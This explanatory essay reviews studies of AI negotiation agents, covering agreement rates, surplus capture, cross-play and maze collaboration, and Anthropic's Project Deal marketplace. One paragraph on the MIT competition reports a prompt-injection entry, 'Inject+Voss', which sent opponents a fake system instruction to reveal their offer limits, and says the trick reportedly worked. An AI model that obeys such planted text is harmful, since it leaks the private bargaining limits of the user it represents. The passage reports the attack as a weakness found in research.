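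The same calculation gives 0.67 for chat-bison, 0.64 for GPT-3.5 and 0.45 for command, compared with published scores of 0.71, 0.66 and 0.49. It is equally close for message length, formatting and internal faithfulness. All twenty published scores, four for each of five models, are within 0.05 of this simple average.

This is arithmetic on the published figures and does not prove that the researchers made a mistake. Real imitation could produce the same pattern if every model moved about halfway towards its opponent on all four measures. It is hard to see how that would happen with the notes, because they are private. GPT-4's notes were short and Claude 2's were long, but neither model was shown the other's. Each could have picked up a style from the other's public messages and carried it over into its notes, but averaging is a simpler explanation.

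The researchers' other evidence is that agreement rates rose in cross-play for every model except Claude 2. GPT-3.5's rate rose only from 46% to 48%, well within the margin of error. The average across the five models rose from 38% in self-play to 46% in cross-play. It would have stayed at 38% if each pair had agreed at the average of its two models' self-play rates. Even if GPT-4's true self-play rate was 42%, the average still rose by five points. Two different models apparently agreed somewhat more often than two copies of the same one. But both players have to accept an agreement, so the increase doesn't show which model, if either, learned from the other.

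"Teaching" is a strong word for this, because the models' training ended before the games began, and Claude 2 lost anything it picked up from an opponent when the next game started. The models that set a good example were also not always strong negotiators. In self-play, chat-bison kept its messages within the limit 99% of the time but reached the fewest agreements of any model.

The paper does not specify whether the cross-play scores cover one player or both. The transcripts mark which agent wrote each note, so counting the words in Claude 2's notes from its games against GPT-4 would show whether the notes got shorter.

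## What later experiments and a real marketplace add

The models of 2023 often failed to close a deal even when a good one was available, but newer models rarely fail this way. In *Diagnosing LLM Negotiation Agents Beyond Deal Rate* (2026), Zhang, Zhang and colleagues had 13 models haggle over a single price in 1,800 negotiations each. Twelve of them, including GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, closed at least 95% of the possible deals. The thirteenth, OpenAI's small 2024 model GPT-4o-mini, closed 52%.

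Some of the improvement may come from how the test records a deal. The EPFL researchers compared the agents' private notes to see whether the two sides had agreed. In the newer test, TERMS-Bench, an agent makes, accepts or rejects an offer in a fixed format, so this comparison is unnecessary.

### A scripted opponent

The opponent in TERMS-Bench is a program. For each negotiation it draws a secret limit (the lowest price it will take as a seller, or the highest it will pay as a buyer), a degree of urgency, and a temperament (conciliatory, neutral or aggressive). Formulas then determine whether it accepts an offer, makes a counteroffer or leaves. GPT-5.2 puts each decision into words but does not influence it. All 13 models faced the same 1,800 situations.

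Because the researchers know both sides' limits, they can calculate what each deal was worth. If a seller would take at least $800 and a buyer would pay up to $1,000, there is a surplus of $200 to divide, and a buyer who settles at $870 captures 65% of it. The twelve stronger models captured between 52% and 69% of the surplus on average across all negotiations in which a deal was possible, counting failures as zero. This average corresponds to U in the 2024 study, and the share captured in completed deals corresponds to U\*.

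The two scores can differ a good deal. ByteDance's Doubao-Seed-2.0-Pro closed 99.9% of the possible deals but took only 52% of the surplus in them. GLM-5.1, from the Chinese company Z.AI, closed the fewest deals of the twelve models, 95%, but took the most surplus per deal, 72%. Claude Opus 4.6 had the best overall result, with 99% and 70%. A mechanical rule closed as many deals as Doubao but captured only 39% of the surplus. With every offer, it gave up 30% of the remaining distance to its limit. For current models, the agreement rate alone is a poor measure of bargaining skill.

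Zhang and colleagues object to tests in which one model plays another, because the score mixes the abilities of both players. In 2024, GPT-3.5 took 0.68 of the points in its competitive deals with Cohere's command, which could mean that GPT-3.5 bargained well or that command bargained badly. GPT-3.5 would probably have averaged less against a tougher model. An opponent that follows the same formulas against everyone avoids this problem and lets researchers trace a bad result to a particular weakness.

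The EPFL researchers can reasonably reply that agents sent out to do business will meet other models. The scripted opponent in TERMS-Bench accepts or rejects an offer based on the price, the time left, its own urgency and temperament, and the pattern of the agent's concessions. The agent can't persuade or deceive it with words. A high score on TERMS-Bench is therefore good evidence that a model handles prices well, but weaker evidence of what it would earn against another company's model.

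A tournament answers part of the objection, because every model meets the same opponents. *Training Language Models for Bilateral Trade with Private Information* (Bergemann, Ghili and colleagues, 2026) reports one with five leading models and 15,000 negotiations over a single price. The same model had both the highest share of the surplus and the highest deal rate. It made aggressive opening offers and then conceded enough to close. The most accommodating strategy produced the lowest share and the fewest deals when its user was buying.

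TERMS-Bench also checks the agent's guess about the other side, which the 2024 measure of external faithfulness did not do. Zhang and colleagues asked the agents to estimate the opponent's limit, urgency and temperament, and compared the estimates with the truth. The leading models' estimates did not improve over ten rounds. Grok 4.20 made the most accurate estimates but came only ninth in surplus. Giving Claude Opus 4.7 the best possible estimate from the evidence so far closed just 1% of the gap between its results and those of a computed ideal strategy. All 13 models did slightly worse when the opponent's wording gave honest hints about its temperament than when it gave few. Apparently, an agent can hold correct beliefs and act in line with them without gaining much from them.

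In the EPFL game, no agreement could be worth less than failing to agree, which was worth zero. In a third of the TERMS-Bench negotiations, the seller's minimum was above the buyer's maximum, so the right course was to walk away. Together, the 13 models closed only one such deal in 7,800 attempts.

However, agents in TERMS-Bench negotiate only one price, so they cannot trade concessions across issues. The benchmark therefore does not test the 2024 finding that models gained little from such trades. TERMS-Bench names richer, multi-issue settings as a next step.

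### Failing without a conflict

When two copies of GPT-4 failed to agree on a lease length that both wanted, the reason may have been partly tactical caution, since neither knew that the other wanted the same length. Tim Davidson and Robert West, who both worked on the study, later moved to a task without this ambiguity. In *The Collaboration Gap* (Davidson, Fourney and colleagues, 2025), they and researchers at Microsoft gave pairs of models a maze to solve together. They explained that negotiations often reward players for withholding information and deceiving each other, which makes it hard to measure collaboration on its own.

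The maze is a six-by-six grid. Each agent gets a copy with about half the squares hidden, and the two copies together show the whole maze. The agents must agree on every step and have up to 50 turns to reach the goal. They can describe the maze however they like. Another model, GPT-4.1, extracts the route from the conversation. The score is the fraction of the shortest route that the pair has covered, so a pair that stops two steps short of the goal on an eight-step route gets 0.75.

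The researchers tested 32 models and included a control that the negotiation study lacked, in which each model first solved mazes alone, once with the full map and once with the map split into two halves that it had to combine. About half the models were nearly perfect with the full map. Only about a third did significantly worse when they had to combine the halves, but almost all did when they had to work with a copy of themselves that held one of the halves.

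This supports the 2024 finding that models fail to agree even when they have no reason to disagree. It also suggests that the problem may not last. GPT-5, the newest OpenAI model in the test, lost almost no performance when it worked with its copy, even in ten-by-ten mazes. The prompt may also have made collaboration look harder than it is by telling the agents that their game was timed and that they should hurry, even though they first needed to compare maps.

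Who spoke first made a large difference. OpenAI's o3 and the weaker GPT-4.1-mini scored 0.77 together when o3 opened the conversation and 0.62 when GPT-4.1-mini did. In its opening messages, o3 defined a coordinate system, stated the starting position and asked for the missing squares. In a sample conversation that GPT-4.1-mini opened, o3 partly copied its partner's looser style and planned only the next few steps. The EPFL negotiation study averaged its results over who went first, which would have hidden an effect like this.

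The negotiation study's claim that models imitate each other in cross-play was withdrawn, but this copying in the maze conversations shows that they sometimes do, at least in messages that both can read.

Davidson and colleagues found better evidence that a strong model can help a weaker one. They let o3 write only the first message, then replaced it with a second copy of GPT-4.1-mini. The two weak agents did much better than a pair that started without help. When it wrote the message, o3 had seen only its own half of the map, so it could not have given away the full solution.

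The maze results also support the 2024 argument that self-play does not reliably predict cross-play. Claude Sonnet 4 did better with some other models than with a copy of itself. The two copies sometimes got stuck confirming a move they had already agreed on. GPT-4.1-mini and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite each did better with a copy of itself than with the other.

### Warm and ruthless instructions

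A model's behavior in a negotiation also depends on its owner's instructions. MIT Sloan's *Even AI won’t tolerate a ruthless negotiator* (2026) reports on a competition in which people from more than 40 countries wrote instructions for negotiating agents. The organizers, including Michelle Vaccaro and Jared Curhan, then ran more than 180,000 negotiations between the agents. Some were over a single price, and others covered several issues that the two sides prioritized differently.

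Warm agents, which were friendly and showed interest in the other side's needs, tended to do better on all the main measures. They reached more deals, claimed more value for themselves, and created more total value for the two sides. Dominant agents were especially good at claiming value, but they tended to have longer conversations, and long conversations were more likely to end without a deal.

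One entry, "The Art of the Deal", had instructions to use ruthless tactics and ignore fairness. Its opponents walked away so often that it struggled to claim value. Another, "Therapist 2.0", had instructions to build rapport above all else and then use what it learned to get as much value as possible from the deal. It did well at reaching agreements, claiming value and creating it.

The organizers did not assign warmth at random, so people who wrote warm prompts may also have written better prompts in other ways. "Therapist 2.0" also did not rely on kindness alone. All the agents ran on GPT-4o-mini, which failed to close almost half the possible deals in TERMS-Bench. Friendliness may matter more for a model that has trouble closing deals than for one that nearly always succeeds.

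The competition used only one model, so it cannot confirm or correct the 2024 ranking of six. It does strengthen the worry that a single set of prompts suited some of those six better than others. The overall winner, "NegoMate", reasoned step by step before negotiating about its goals, the importance of each issue and the point at which it would walk away. The private notes in the EPFL study served a similar purpose, so they look like a sensible choice.

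The competition also exposed a weakness that neither the EPFL game nor a scripted opponent would reveal. An agent called "Inject+Voss" sent its opponents what looked like a system instruction, asking them to list their opening, intermediate and final offers and promising that the agent would not see the answer. According to MIT Sloan, the trick worked well, especially for claiming value. A similar message might also get the EPFL agents to reveal the acceptable offers in their private notes, but the 2024 study did not test this.

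### Real goods and unequal agents

Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) describes a market in which agents traded real belongings. In December 2025, Claude interviewed 69 employees at the company's San Francisco office, for less than ten minutes each, about what they wanted to sell and buy and at what prices. Each employee had a budget of $100. Their agents then advertised, haggled and closed deals on the office messaging system without consulting them. The agents made 186 deals worth just over $4,000, and the employees handed over the goods, including a snowboard and 19 ping-pong balls.

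Every agent in that market ran on Claude Opus 4.5, then Anthropic's strongest model, so the real trades cannot show what happens when a strong model bargains with a weak one. That comparison relies on three parallel markets with the same people and belongings, in which nobody carried out the deals. In two of these, each person had an even chance of having Opus 4.5 or the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 as their agent.

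Across the four markets, 161 items sold at least twice. For the same item, Opus got $2.68 more than Haiku as a seller and paid $2.45 less as a buyer. The median price was $12 and the mean $20.05, so the gap was 12% to 22% of a typical price. People whose agent was Opus also completed about two more deals each. In one case, the same buyer and seller agreed on $65 for a broken folding bike when Opus was selling and $38 when Haiku was.

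The employees rated deals by the two models as about equally fair, with averages of 4.05 and 4.06 on a scale whose midpoint, 4, means fair. Of the 28 people who had Opus in one mixed market and Haiku in the other, 17 preferred what Opus got them and 11 preferred what Haiku got them. Anthropic concludes that people with the weaker agent did not notice their disadvantage. This may be right, but with only 28 people it is hard to tell a modest preference from none. If nobody had a preference, a split at least this uneven would still occur by chance about one time in three.

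Anthropic assigned the models at random and compared prices for the same items, so the price gap probably comes from the difference between Opus and Haiku. But the participants were Anthropic employees who had volunteered and were dealing with colleagues, and one asked his agent to be nice for that reason. Strangers, or firms with real money at stake, might exploit a weak agent much more. Every agent was a version of Claude, so the experiment can't show how Claude would do against another company's model. Anthropic also sells both models and has an interest in showing that the better one is worth having, though it publicized the less flattering result that customers may not notice when they lose out.

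Instructions to bargain aggressively had no statistically significant effect on prices or the chance of a sale. Aggressive sellers got about $6 more per item, but almost all of that came from the higher prices they had asked for in their interviews. This fits the 2024 trial in which GPT-3.5 did about equally well whether its prompt called it an expert negotiator or an awful one. It is harder to reconcile with the MIT competition, which used much more elaborate instructions and had far more negotiations in which to detect an effect.

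### Does the stronger model win?

The 2024 study reported, on thin evidence, that GPT-4 sometimes lost to weaker models. *Project Deal* suggests the opposite, at least among one company's models. In *When LLM Agents Negotiate*, Liang and Xu (2026) tested the question more widely, with nine models from OpenAI, Google and Alibaba in 9,840 negotiations. In each one, a buyer and a seller negotiate a quantity of goods and a total payment, and the buyer knows more about demand than the seller does. The quantity determines how much profit there is to divide, while the payment only moves money between the two sides.

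More capable models created more value. Before deductions for delay, flagship models achieved 98.9% of the highest possible joint profit, compared with 91.0% for the weakest group. The weakest group also accepted contracts that lost money for one side in 19.2% of negotiations, while the flagships never did. The EPFL game could not have revealed this kind of mistake because it had no bad deals.

Who got the profit depended much more on the company that made the model. In self-play, the buyer's average share was 40% with OpenAI's models, 50% with Google's and 70% with Alibaba's Qwen models. A high buyer's share in self-play means the same model gives a lot away as a seller. When flagship models from different companies negotiated, Qwen kept only 27% as a seller. Within a single family, though, the stronger model tended to win. Against GPT-5.2 as the seller, a GPT-5.2 buyer got 37.9% and a GPT-5-mini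 buyer got 35.2%.

Liang and Xu use these results to qualify *Project Deal*, arguing that an upgrade within one model family may bring better terms, but a capable model from another company can still bargain badly. TERMS-Bench partly supports this. Google's Gemma 4 31B, which is small enough for others to download and run, captured 64% of the surplus, the same as Gemini 3.1 Pro and more than GPT-5.5's 61%. Claude Opus 4.7 did slightly worse than its predecessor, Opus 4.6. So the 2024 result that a generally stronger model can lose to a weaker one remains plausible across companies, but GPT-4's loss to GPT-3.5, from the same company, looks less typical.

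Instructions could outweigh all of this. Liang and Xu told agents how much value they would lose with each round of delay. Among the factors the experiment varied, these figures accounted for 90% of the variation in how the two sides split the profit. Telling a model exactly how much it loses by waiting seems to affect its bargaining far more than asking it to be tough.

### Trading across issues

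There is less evidence on whether newer models can find trades between issues. The supply-chain agents created a lot of value by choosing good quantities, but their prompts contained the formulas for both sides' payoffs, which the EPFL agents never saw. The MIT competition included games over several issues but used only GPT-4o-mini. The one-sided concessions that Cosentino and colleagues observed in newer agents suggest that models since 2023 still have trouble finding these trades.

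*PieArena*, a benchmark from 2026, comes closer to the EPFL design. It uses realistic cases from business-school negotiation courses and has models play copies of themselves, other models and people. Its ranking method corrects for systematic differences between the players' starting positions. *PieArena language agents negotiating against Yale MBAs*, a post by the benchmark's creators on the forum LessWrong, reports that their agents outperform trained Yale MBAs. That is a much higher standard than the even split that the 2024 models barely beat. But outperforming people doesn't show that the agents find the best available trades, because human negotiators routinely overlook them too, as Bergemann and colleagues note from earlier research.
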